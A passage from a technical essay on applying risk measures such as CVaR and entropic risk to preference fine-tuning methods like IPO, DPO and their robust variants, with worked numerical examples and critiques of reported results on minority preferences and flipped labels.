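Horwitz and colleagues state that risk over annotators or opponents changes the solution for each prompt, while risk over prompts or response pairs affects only the course of training. The second claim follows from the squared loss. A policy that meets every target has zero loss on every pair and every prompt. Losses cannot be negative, so by monotonicity no policy can have a lower risk. CVaR and entropic risk are both zero only when all the losses are zero, so the solution is the same as under the mean. Until training reaches that solution, the risk measure over prompts or pairs determines which missed targets receive the largest gradients.

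This argument holds only if the win rates against a fixed $\mu$ are exact and the policy can meet all its targets at once, and neither is a safe assumption in practice.

Developers rarely have exact win rates. The version of IPO that runs on recorded comparisons, as Calandriello and colleagues give it, averages

$$\Big(h_\theta(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

over preferred responses $y_w$ and rejected responses $y_l$. Every label pulls the log odds towards the same distance, $1/(2\beta)$, in favour of whichever response won. If a fraction $p$ of labels favour response 1, the opposing pulls settle at $(p - 0.5)/\beta$, which is the correct target for two responses that serve equally often as opponents. But the loss on individual labels never falls to zero when people disagree, and the minority's labels have the larger losses. CVaR over individual comparisons therefore shifts the answer,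 even for a fully flexible policy.

The two groups of annotators from the first section show how much the placement of the risk measure matters. Group A, with 80% of annotators, prefers response 1 with probability 0.9, and group B, with the other 20%, prefers it with probability 0.2. The table uses CVaR with $a = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that produces the two responses with equal probability.

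| Where CVaR applies | $\beta h$ for response 1 over response 2 | How often the policy gives response 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the mean) | 0.26 | 93% |
| Annotators, inside the win rate | 0.26 | 93% |
| The two groups' average losses | 0.12 | 77% |
| Individual labelled comparisons | 0.02 | 55% |

The second row equals the first because the worst annotators differ between the two responses. The half of the annotators who like response 1 least are the half who like response 2 most, so the two adjustments cancel. At $a = 0.2$ the adjustments no longer cancel. Group B sets the score of response 1, group A sets the score of response 2, and the policy gives response 1 in 62% of cases. In the last row, any $a$ of 0.48 or less would leave the policy at its reference despite the 76% majority.

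Horwitz and colleagues' group experiment is closer to the third row than to the second. "Group risk" can refer to two different objectives in their paper. In the general formula it is inside the win rate, but in the implementation notes it applies to the outer mix of safety categories. If each prompt belongs to one category, the version in the notes is a form of risk over prompts, and by their argument it leaves each prompt's solution unchanged.

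The claim about response pairs also depends on keeping $\rho$ separate from $\mu$. In the usual offline data, one sampler supplies both responses, and each serves as the other's opponent. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the IPO optimum as an explicit function of this sampling distribution. Reweighting recorded pairs can therefore change the target by also changing the opponents.

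### When prompts share capacity

The flexible policy in the argument has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so improving its responses to one prompt may worsen its responses to another.

In an extreme case, one number $h$ must serve two kinds of prompt. The target is 0 on 90% of prompts and 2 on the remaining 10%. The mean loss, $0.9h^2 + 0.1(h-2)^2$, is lowest at $h = 0.2$, where the common prompts have a loss of 0.04 and the rare ones 3.24. CVaR with $a = 0.2$ gives the rare prompts half the weight and moves the solution to $h = 1$, where every prompt has a loss of 1. The average loss rises from 0.36 to 1. With a separate number for each kind of prompt, both objectives would be minimized at 0 and 2, with no trade-off.

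*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for kernel ridge regression, a squared-loss method whose models range from linear to very flexible. If the class of models contains the true function, every weighting of the inputs leads to that function with enough data. If it doesn't, the weights determine which approximation the method converges to. The paper also cites an experiment by Byrd and Lipton on a deep classifier, in which the weights had an effect early in training, but it faded once the network had separated the classes.

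IPO is also a squared-loss regression, so the analogy is reasonable, though the theorem assumes weights fixed in advance and CVaR's weights change with the losses. A very large model trained for a long time may come close to the flexible case. But preference fine-tuning is usually brief, and Horwitz and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. Risk over prompts is therefore likely to affect the policy that such training produces. These limits are also the only reason to want the protection it offers, since a policy that could fit every prompt would not need to favour the hard ones.

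### The order of nesting

With more than one source of variation, one has to decide which to summarise first. Suppose two annotators have losses of 0 and 4 on prompt X, and both have a loss of 2 on prompt Y. Taking the higher loss on each prompt and then averaging over prompts gives $(4 + 2)/2 = 3$. Averaging over annotators and then taking the worst prompt gives 2, because both prompts average 2. Only the first result reflects the annotators' disagreement on X.

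That comparison reverses the order of the mean and the worst case, and it also moves the worst case from annotators to prompts. Reversing the order alone makes no difference here, because the annotators' means over the two prompts are 1 and 3, and the worse of them is again 3. It does make a difference if the losses on Y are changed to 4 and 0, so that each annotator is badly served on one prompt. The worst loss on each prompt is then 4, which gives a mean of 4, while each annotator's mean over the prompts is 2. Which number is right depends on whether the aim is to avoid upsetting anyone on any prompt or to treat each person acceptably overall.

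Horwitz and colleagues discuss the same choice for groups and opponents. One can find each group's hardest opponents and then the worst-served groups, or find the worst-served groups for each opponent and then the hardest opponents. They rightly call the order a modelling decision, but also say that the two orders give the same result when at least one of the measures is an expectation. The 4-against-2 example, with opponents in place of prompts, is a counterexample to that claim. Convexity guarantees only that applying the risk measure first and then averaging never gives a lower number than averaging first.

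Entropic risk removes the need to choose if both levels use the same $\lambda$ and the opponent is drawn independently of the group. The inner logarithm and the outer exponential then cancel, so nesting in either order gives the entropic risk over all combinations. Nested CVaRs do not simplify this way. With $a = 0.1$, each level can multiply a case's weight by 10, so two levels can multiply it by 100, which is much more cautious than "the worst 10%" suggests.

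### DPO, KTO and GRPO

Horwitz and colleagues extend their method to three other algorithms by keeping IPO's squared distance and changing the opponents and the risk measure. For DPO, the opponents come from the reference policy, and entropic risk gives each response the score

$$S(y) = -\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y''\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{-\lambda P(y\succ y'')}\big].$$

This puts more weight on the reference responses that beat $y$. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the score becomes the average win rate against the reference policy. The paper treats this win rate as equivalent to DPO's reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model the two rank responses identically, but the gaps between scores differ. For the two groups of annotators, with $\beta = 0.1$, the win-rate gap of 0.26 gives odds of 13 to 1, compared with about 100,000 to 1 under DPO. The method is better understood as IPO against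 the reference policy than as DPO with a risk measure added. Taking CVaR of DPO's log loss over recorded pairs gives a different method, which has the sensitivity to minority labels shown in the table above.

KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, normally learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, and it borrows the idea that losses weigh more than gains from behavioural economics. The risk-adjusted analogue uses pairwise preferences instead, a difference the paper acknowledges. Its weights follow an S-shaped curve, rising for opponents that $y$ is less likely to beat and then levelling off, so a single very hard opponent cannot dominate as it can under entropic risk.

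GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and judges each against the rest of the group. Here the opponents are the other samples, and the adversary pays a KL charge with the arguments reversed, $\frac1\tau\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,q)$. The weights in the paper are proportional to $\mu(y'')/(\mu_0 - P(y\succ y''))$, where $\mu_0$ is a constant. These increase with the chance that $y$ wins, so they favour the easiest opponents, although the text describes them as favouring the hardest. Solving the stated problem gives

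$$q(y'') = \frac{\mu(y'')}{\tau\,\big(c + P(y\succ y'')\big)},$$

with $c$ chosen to make the weights sum to one, and this does favour the hardest. The ordinary average returns as $\tau$ approaches 0, when reweighting becomes prohibitively expensive, and not as $\tau$ goes to infinity, as the paper has it. An implementation that copied the printed weights would be risk-seeking.

### The tail of the loss and the tail of the reward

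All of these objectives start from comparisons. Another family takes the tail of the reward, which changes what "the worst 10%" refers to. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, which it credits to Chaudhary and colleagues. The policy samples responses, and training maximises the average regularised reward over the worst fraction of them.

The tail of a preference loss contains recorded pairs that the model ranks wrongly, while the tail of the reward contains outputs that score badly. In one invented pair, both responses are poor, with rewards of −4 and −7, and the annotator preferred the one that scores −4. The reward gap of 3 gives a log loss of only 0.05. In a second invented pair, both responses are good, with rewards of 5 and 6, and the annotator preferred the one that scores 5. The log loss is 1.31. CVaR of the loss would concentrate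 on the second pair, where the model may only have ranked two good responses differently from one annotator. CVaR of the reward would concentrate on responses like those in the first pair.

Under IPO, the tail of the loss can include pairs that the model ranks correctly. With $\beta = 0.1$, each label's target is a log-odds shift of 5. A correctly ranked pair with a shift of 12 has a loss of 49, while a pair that training has not moved has a loss of 25.

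The reward tail is closer to what most people mean by a bad outcome, but it relies more heavily on the reward model. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, which made it hard to say which group is worst off. When the tail is taken over many prompts, that constant could also lift all of one prompt's responses out of the worst 10%. A tail over several responses to the same prompt avoids this problem because the constant shifts them all equally.

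## What happens when training concentrates on the highest losses?

A risk measure is easiest to apply to recorded preference pairs, because the developer only has to change how much each pair counts. CVaR and entropic risk give the most weight to the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly. Some of these pairs come from rare prompts or from people whose preferences count for little in the average, and others are mislabeled.

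### The gradient under each measure

DPO's loss on a pair depends on a single number, the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO formula. This number is the margin $z$, and it is positive if training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response and away from the other one. The loss is $\ell = -\log\sigma(z)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The three gradients are

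$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{mean:} && -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-z)\,\nabla z\big],\\
&\text{CVaR:} && -\,\frac1a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{\ell>\zeta\}\,\sigma(-z)\,\nabla z\big],\\
&\text{entropic risk:} && -\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)^{-\lambda}\,\sigma(-z)\,\nabla z\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)^{-\lambda}\big]}.
\end{aligned}$$

In the CVaR line, $\zeta$ is the VaR, and a pair whose loss equals $\zeta$ gets partial weight. Since the loss falls as the margin rises, CVaR keeps the pairs with the lowest margins and multiplies each of their gradients by $1/a$. The entropic line comes from differentiating $\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ and substituting $e^{\ell} = 1/\sigma(z)$.

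Suppose a dataset has three equally common pairs with margins of 2, 0 and −4. The last three columns give the factor that multiplies each pair's $\nabla z$.

| Margin $z$ | Loss | Mean | CVaR, $a = 2/3$ | Entropic, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 1.47 | 2.79 |

The worst pair accounts for 61% of the total under the mean, 66% under CVaR, and 98% under entropic risk. CVaR raises the share only slightly because it gives the two pairs in the tail equal weight.

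The measures differ most on badly wrong pairs. Ordinary DPO's factor cannot exceed 1 and CVaR's cannot exceed $1/a$, but entropic risk has no limit on how much more one badly wrong pair can count than another. At $\lambda = 1$ the factor before normalisation is exactly $e^{-z}$, so a pair with a margin of −8 counts about 55 times as much as one with a margin of −4.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is 0 and every loss is 0.69. Entropic risk then weights all pairs equally, and there are no worst pairs for CVaR to select. The weights start to matter once training has raised some margins but not others.

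### Minority labels and wrong labels

A margin can stay low because other people gave the opposite answer to the same question. In the running example, 76% of labels favour response 1, and minimising average log loss gives a matching probability $p = 0.76$ that response 1 is preferred.

Now take CVaR over the individual labels. As long as $p$ is above 0.5, the labels for response 2 have the higher loss, so all of them are in the tail. They make up 0.24 of the data, and labels for response 1 fill the remaining $a - 0.24$. The tail loss is therefore

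$$\frac1a\Big[-0.24\log(1-p) - (a-0.24)\log p\Big],$$

which is lowest at $p = 1 - 0.24/a$. Once $a$ is 0.48 or less, labels for response 2 would fill at least half of the tail at any $p$ above 0.5, and the same holds for response 1 below 0.5. The solution is then 0.5, and the policy stays at the reference, as it does under IPO.

Entropic risk has a similar effect. Minimising $0.76\,p^{-\lambda} + 0.24\,(1-p)^{-\lambda}$ gives

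$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\log\frac{0.76}{0.24}.$$

| CVaR, $a$ | $p$ | Entropic, $\lambda$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.48 or less | 0.50 | 5 | 0.55 |

Under the entropic formula, the score gap shrinks by a factor of $1+\lambda$. If the policy is flexible enough to fit every prompt separately, this factor is the same on all prompts, so entropic DPO over individual labels has the same solution as ordinary DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $1+\lambda$. A developer could get that solution without a risk measure by strengthening the KL penalty.

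Whether moving towards 0.5 is an improvement depends on where the 24% of labels for response 2 came from. In the first section, groups A and B had different preferences, and two thirds of these labels came from group B. The rest came from members of group A who disagreed with their own group. A more even policy serves group B better, although CVaR over individual labels also gives more weight to the dissenters in group A. If instead everyone prefers response 1 and 24% of the labels were recorded the wrong way round, the right value of $p$ is 1 and any step towards 0.5 is an error. The dataset is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the losses cannot distinguish them.

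Disagreement on this scale is common. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, about 16% of labels would go against the majority, and CVaR would return 0.5 for any $a$ below about 0.33. The policy would then learn nothing from training on the worst 10%. Real pairs are not equally contested, and a large network could in principle memorise each label, since most pairs have only one. But brief fine-tuning usually stops well before that, so some labels will still have high losses because most people disagree with them.

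CVaR can also make the policy less confident on prompts that have a clear answer. Suppose half of the comparisons are on a prompt with 76% agreement and half are on a prompt with 95% agreement. With $a = 0.6$, $p$ stays at 0.76 on the contested prompt but falls from 0.95 to 0.76 on the clear one. At $p = 0.95$, each of the few dissenting labels on the clear prompt has a loss of 3.00, and the easiest way to reduce the tail loss is to lower $p$ there. With $a = 0.3$, both prompts end up at 0.52.

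### KLDPO and WDPO

Lower confidence can be worthwhile if the model's users differ from the people who labelled its data. If only 24% of users preferred response 1, lowering $p$ from 0.76 to 0.60 would reduce the average log loss from 1.15 to 0.82. For the original labellers, the same change raises the loss only from 0.55 to 0.61.

This kind of shift is the target of Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They train DPO against the worst distribution of prompts, responses and labels near the observed one. The KL version, KLDPO, limits the KL divergence from the data. In practice it weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$, which is entropic weighting with $\lambda = 1/\tau$. The Wasserstein version, WDPO, lets the adversary move the data points themselves, at a cost that grows with the distance. Its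 practical form adds a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \rho_0\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{d}\,\ell\|^2},$$

where $d$ is the input data. WDPO therefore discourages policies whose loss changes sharply when the input changes slightly, and it does not need to pick out any high-loss pairs.

In a small test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on labels generated from a mixture of two rewards, one for fearful text and one for angry text, with fear dominant. They evaluated the models on mixtures that gave anger increasing weight. DPO did best when the evaluation mixture was close to the training mixture and got sharply worse as the two diverged, while the robust methods, KLDPO and WDPO, stayed stable. The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately. Both robust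 methods beat DPO on all five objectives in the evaluation, including three not used in training.

In the largest test, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and paired the responses with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores. They evaluated the models on six public benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores changed most on instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and multi-step reasoning (MUSR).

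| Llama model | Method | $\lambda = 1/\tau$ | IFEval | MATH | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | DPO | – | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3B | KLDPO | 200 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8B | DPO | – | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8B | KLDPO | 100 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 8B | KLDPO | 200 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The gains in instruction following and mathematics are large, as is the drop in multi-step reasoning on the 8B model. But the comparison is weak evidence about tail protection. DPO's mathematics score is lower on the 8B model than on the 3B model, which suggests that ordinary DPO damaged the larger one. KLDPO may have done better mainly by doing less damage. The results table omits scores for the models before preference fine-tuning. Those scores would help to settle this, as would a DPO run with a larger $\beta$. WDPO, which Xu and colleagues tested on the two smaller models, made less difference.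 On the 3B model it raised instruction following to 0.62 and lowered mathematics to 0.06.

The values of $\lambda$ are also extreme. At $\lambda = 200$, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets 22,000 times the weight, so once the losses have spread out, training is close to minimising the single worst loss. If some labels had been wrong, training at this setting would have been very sensitive to them. In this test the labels came from a reward model that chose between the best and worst of ten responses, so the two responses in a pair were probably seldom close in quality.

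Xu and colleagues also bound the error in the trained parameters relative to those that unlimited data would give. For policies whose log probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for both robust methods, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving it takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and 4 times as much for DPO. They attribute the slower rate to the difficulty of analysing the robust loss and leave open whether a better proof would improve it. The KLDPO bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

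### Reweighting parts of a response

Entropic weighting can also be much milder. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) apply it to spans of the model's own responses during reinforcement learning. Their method, DRTO, builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which derives a reward for each token from a DPO-trained model. DRTO cuts each response into at most eight spans, at points where the model gave the next token a probability below 0.05, because such tokens often mark a new step in the reasoning. Each span's loss is the mean of its token losses, which are high where the response turned out worse than the policy's average from that point.

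The KL version of DRTO sets a KL budget of 0.01 and finds the matching $\lambda$ on every batch. For the ten losses in the earlier section, this budget would raise the weight of the worst prompt from 10% to only about 14%. Another version uses the chi-squared divergence, a different measure of distance from the data, and minimises

$$\text{mean} + \sqrt{\rho}\times\text{standard deviation}, \qquad \rho = 0.1.$$

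The formula gives the exact worst case as long as no span's loss is more than 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. Beyond that point, it would give the lowest-loss spans negative weight and so would no longer be monotone.

Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared it with RTO.

| Method | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | GSM8K in Spanish | MATH-500 (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
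|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 73.2 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| DRTO, KL | 77.3 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| DRTO, chi-squared | 78.7 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 |

On the 500 problems in MATH-500, the chi-squared version solved 22 more than RTO and the KL version solved 4 more. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Weighting whole responses instead of spans gave 18.6 on MATH-500 with either divergence, so using spans appears to matter for the chi-squared version but changed the KL version's result by only one problem. When the training and test problems both came from GSM8K, RTO scored 80.2 and the two robust versions scored 80.1 and 79.8, so the robust versions made little difference without a shift between training and test problems.

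On programming tasks with Qwen3-8B, the KL version reached 70.2 accuracy on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, compared with 60.6 for RTO and 69.4 for supervised fine-tuning alone. Most of its gain over RTO therefore recovered what RTO had lost. On HumanEval, another programming benchmark, the KL version scored 2.4 points below RTO. Training took 16–17% longer than with RTO.

### DPO-PRO

DRTO avoids recorded labels when it chooses its weights, but its rewards still come from models trained on them. A more direct way to limit the damage from unreliable labels is to restrict what the adversary may change. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let it alter only the label of each pair and leave the mix of prompts and responses alone. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a soft label $q$ for each pair, which is an estimate of the probability that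 people prefer response 1. This can come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to an AI judge or the score gap from a reward model. The adversary may choose any probability $\hat p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(\hat p - q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

If the policy favours response 1, the worst case is $\hat p = q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, or 0 if that is negative. If it favours response 2, the worst case is $\hat p = q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, or 1 if that exceeds 1. Training then replaces $q$ with $\hat p$ in the usual log loss.

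DPO-PRO applies a risk measure to the label of each pair, then takes an ordinary mean over pairs. This order keeps a contested pair from affecting a clear one. With $\rho = 0.1$, a pair with $q = 0.76$ drops to 0.62 and a pair with $q = 0.95$ to 0.88, whereas CVaR over pooled labels could lower both to the same value. A pair with $q = 0.6$ drops to 0.5, because the adversary can reverse its majority.

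Kim and colleagues show that DPO-PRO is equivalent to DPO plus a penalty on confidence. The penalty is the size of the margin, $|z|$, times a coefficient that is largest when $q$ is near 0.5. With hard labels of 0 or 1, the coefficient is zero and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Most human preference data has one hard label per pair, so DPO-PRO offers no protection on such data unless the developer first softens the labels, for example to 0.95 and 0.05.

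To test it, the researchers fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs. They took the true preference probabilities from a reward model and simulated flips by mixing each probability with one minus that probability. At a flip rate of 0.3, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.66. At 0.6 it becomes 0.42, so the training label favours the wrong response. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained policy's response above the dataset's preferred response.

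| Method | No flips | Flip rate 0.3 | Flip rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

In Kim and colleagues' own results at a noise level of 0.3, Dr. DPO, an earlier robust method, leads on win rate, average reward and GPT-4o-mini's judgement, and even plain DPO beats DPO-PRO on all three. This contradicts their claim that DPO-PRO wins on the reward-model measures at every noise level. DPO-PRO's clearest advantage is at 0.6, where the labels favour the wrong response on average. It is best to learn little from such data, and a strong penalty on confidence achieves this.

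In another test they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in which workers can make a limited number of calls. DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons at a flip rate of 0.3, against 45.0% for DPO. Without flips it won 35.3%, against 55.0% for DPO. It is odd that DPO-PRO did so much better with worse labels, which suggests that chance strongly affected both results, including the apparent large loss from robustness on clean data. A later version, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2026), reports performance comparable to an older method in which the model revises its own reward functions, with much less computation when the model is in use.

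Another approach applies the caution to the estimated reward. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, reduce a response's reward more when it has fewer informative comparisons. This makes the model less likely to produce poorly tested responses, whatever their loss. In the paper's language model test, a related adjustment left the accuracy of the model's preferences at 0.58 (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.67), so the test could have detected only a large effect.

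### Dr. DPO and the opposite weighting

A method that expects flipped labels has a reason to trust high-loss pairs less. Changing the sign of the exponent in entropic risk does this:

$$-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda\ell}\big].$$

The weight on a pair is now proportional to $\sigma(z)^{\lambda}$, which falls as the model gets the pair more wrong. For the margins of 2, 0 and −4, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives gradient factors of 0.19, 0.60 and 0.22, so the worst pair loses most of its influence. In the 76% example, $p$ rises from 0.76 to 0.91. This is an improvement if the other 24% of labels are mistakes, but if they reflect the preferences of a minority, it makes the result worse for that minority.

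Wu, Xie and colleagues introduced Dr. DPO in 2024, and published descriptions of it imply both more and less weight on high losses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, describe it as optimising against worst-case pairs, which taken literally means giving high losses more weight, as KLDPO does. They also describe it as a defence against flipped labels, which requires giving high losses less weight.

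Kim and colleagues' results fit the second description better. A method that gives high-loss pairs less weight favours the majority of labels, so it should do well when most labels are right and badly when most are wrong. Dr. DPO came first on all three measures at a flip rate of 0.3, but at 0.6 it fell below plain DPO on two of them. It therefore probably gives high-loss pairs less weight, which would make it risk-seeking in the loss despite its origin in distributionally robust optimisation. Win rates are only indirect evidence of the formula, so anyone who reuses the method should check the sign of the exponent in the code.

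### DoRA

A developer who wants to emphasise hard pairs but not wrong ones needs some information besides the loss. Zhu and colleagues get it from a classifier. Their concern is data that mixes human-preferred responses with responses from language models, and they warn that a few mislabelled outliers can dominate ordinary KL-based training. Their method, DoRA, gives each example a score $\tilde h$ for how closely its responses resemble the preferred ones. It multiplies the loss by this score before applying entropic risk:

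$$\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\tilde h\ell}\big].$$

Suppose a mislabelled pair has a loss of 4 and a score of 0.25, and a correctly labelled but difficult pair has a loss of 2 and a score of 1. Under plain entropic risk with $\lambda = 1$, the mislabelled pair gets 7 times as much weight as the difficult one. When the scores are applied, the difficult pair gets 11 times as much weight as the mislabelled one.

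This only works if the classifier recognises bad examples. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs, a small BERT model, on the same preference data, with the chosen responses as positive examples and the rejected ones as negative examples. It can average out scattered errors over many pairs, but if annotators all make the same mistake, the classifier will learn it. A minority's preferred responses may also score low because they differ from most chosen responses, so the filter could remove examples from the people the risk measure was meant to help.

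The researchers tested DoRA on dialogue and summarisation. Each prompt had four responses, two from the original data and two from another language model. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the data. The researchers used three ranking losses: RRHF, LIRE and a version of DPO for ranked lists. They also tested each half of the method alone, which makes this one of the more direct tests of entropic weighting. The table gives win rates in per cent, presumably all for Mistral-7B, since the full method's figures match those for that model.

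| Task and loss | Ordinary mean | Entropic risk only | Classifier scores only | Both (DoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, DPO for lists | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| Dialogue, RRHF | 76.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| Dialogue, LIRE | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Summaries, DPO for lists | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Summaries, RRHF | 70.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, LIRE | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

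Entropic risk alone gained at most one point and lost up to 17. Zhu and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 1 for all three losses, but the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the loss, so its strength must have differed between them. That may explain part of the damage to RRHF and LIRE. Adding the scores prevented most of the damage, but it is hard to see why entropic risk and the scores should each lower RRHF by about 20 points on summaries when used alone, yet add 2 when combined. Such large swings make the smaller gains in the table less convincing.

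On the original pairs from the dialogue data, the methods were much closer. With Mistral-7B, win rates were 74.8% for DPO, 75.2% for Dr. DPO, 75.4% for DoRA and 77.8% for Robust DPO, with uncertainties of about 2 points. Robust DPO, by Chowdhury and colleagues, corrects the loss for a known rate of flipped labels. With Llama-3.1-8B, DoRA was ahead with 75.4%, compared with 74.2% for Robust DPO.

### CVaR with corrupted comparisons

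DoRA still uses the loss to decide which pairs to emphasise, so a wrong label can increase its own weight. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid this by handling label errors and risk separately. They first estimate a reward from the comparisons in a way that limits the effect of any one label, then apply CVaR to the rewards of the policy's outputs instead of the preference losses.

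In their setting, the policy produces one trajectory, or sequence of actions, in each of $K$ rounds. A person compares it with a fixed reference trajectory, and an adversary who sees the resulting label may flip it, up to $C$ times in total. Before the label arrives, the algorithm calculates an uncertainty $u$, which measures how poorly the existing data covers this kind of comparison. If $u$ exceeds a limit $\chi$, the comparison gets a weight of $\chi/u$ instead of 1. This reduces the influence of unfamiliar comparisons, where a false label could distort the estimate most. Because the weight is already set when the label arrives, a surprising label cannot increase it.

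Ni and Lai measure regret, the total shortfall over all rounds between the best possible CVaR of the reward and the CVaR that the algorithm achieved. Up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, they prove that it is at most of order

$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{a}}}_{\text{ordinary learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,a}}_{\text{flipped labels}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features in the reward and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities. Reducing $a$ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the learning term by about 3 and the corruption term by 10. The difference arises because CVaR can multiply the weight of a single trajectory by $1/a$, and an adversary can aim its flips at exactly those trajectories, while the weights still average 1 over all trajectories. Caution about rare outcomes therefore makes each false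 label more expensive even when the estimation is robust.

The guarantee assumes that the reward is exactly linear in known features, that the algorithm is given an upper limit on $C$, and that it can find the best policy exactly at each step. None of these holds for a language model. The bound is also most useful when flips are rare. If the adversary flips a fixed share of labels, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the guarantee on average regret per round stops improving with more training. Careless labelling that gets 5% of comparisons wrong counts towards $C$, but ordinary disagreement does not, because the preference model already allows for people sometimes choosing the lower-reward trajectory.

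The experiments use a small synthetic problem with nine choices and four outcomes, over 6,000 rounds with $a = 0.2$. With 20 flips and known outcome probabilities, the algorithm's total regret was 2,603 to 2,700, depending on the attack. A version that allowed for the same number of flips but weighted all comparisons equally had about twice the regret. A version that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than the robust one, because it assumed less uncertainty and explored less. But its confidence region for the reward was no longer reliable, and with 80 flips, none of the ten trials had a region that contained the true reward throughout training.

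## Who is protected, and what does it cost the average?

CVaR over recorded pairs limits the average loss of groups that nobody has recorded, which most methods for protecting minorities cannot do, but it is vulnerable to wrong labels. A developer who knows the groups can protect them more directly by applying a risk measure to their average losses. Both methods usually raise the average loss on the training data, unless a single policy can serve everyone at once.

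### Groups that nobody has named

Let $G$ be any group that makes up a share $g$ of the training data. For any threshold $\zeta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid G] \;\le\; \zeta + \mathbb{E}\big[(L-\zeta)_+\mid G\big] \;\le\; \zeta + \frac1g\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\zeta)_+\big].$$

The first step holds because a number never exceeds its positive part. The second adds the positive parts from outside the group, which can only raise the total. Now let $\zeta$ be the VaR at tail fraction $a$. The expected excess over it is $a(\mathrm{CVaR}_a - \zeta)$, so

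$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid G] \;\le\; \zeta + \frac ag\,\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_a-\zeta\big).$$

If $g \ge a$, the fraction $a/g$ is at most 1 and the right-hand side is at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_a$. If $g < a$ and losses cannot be negative, as with the log loss and IPO's squared loss, the right-hand side is at most $(a/g)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_a$.

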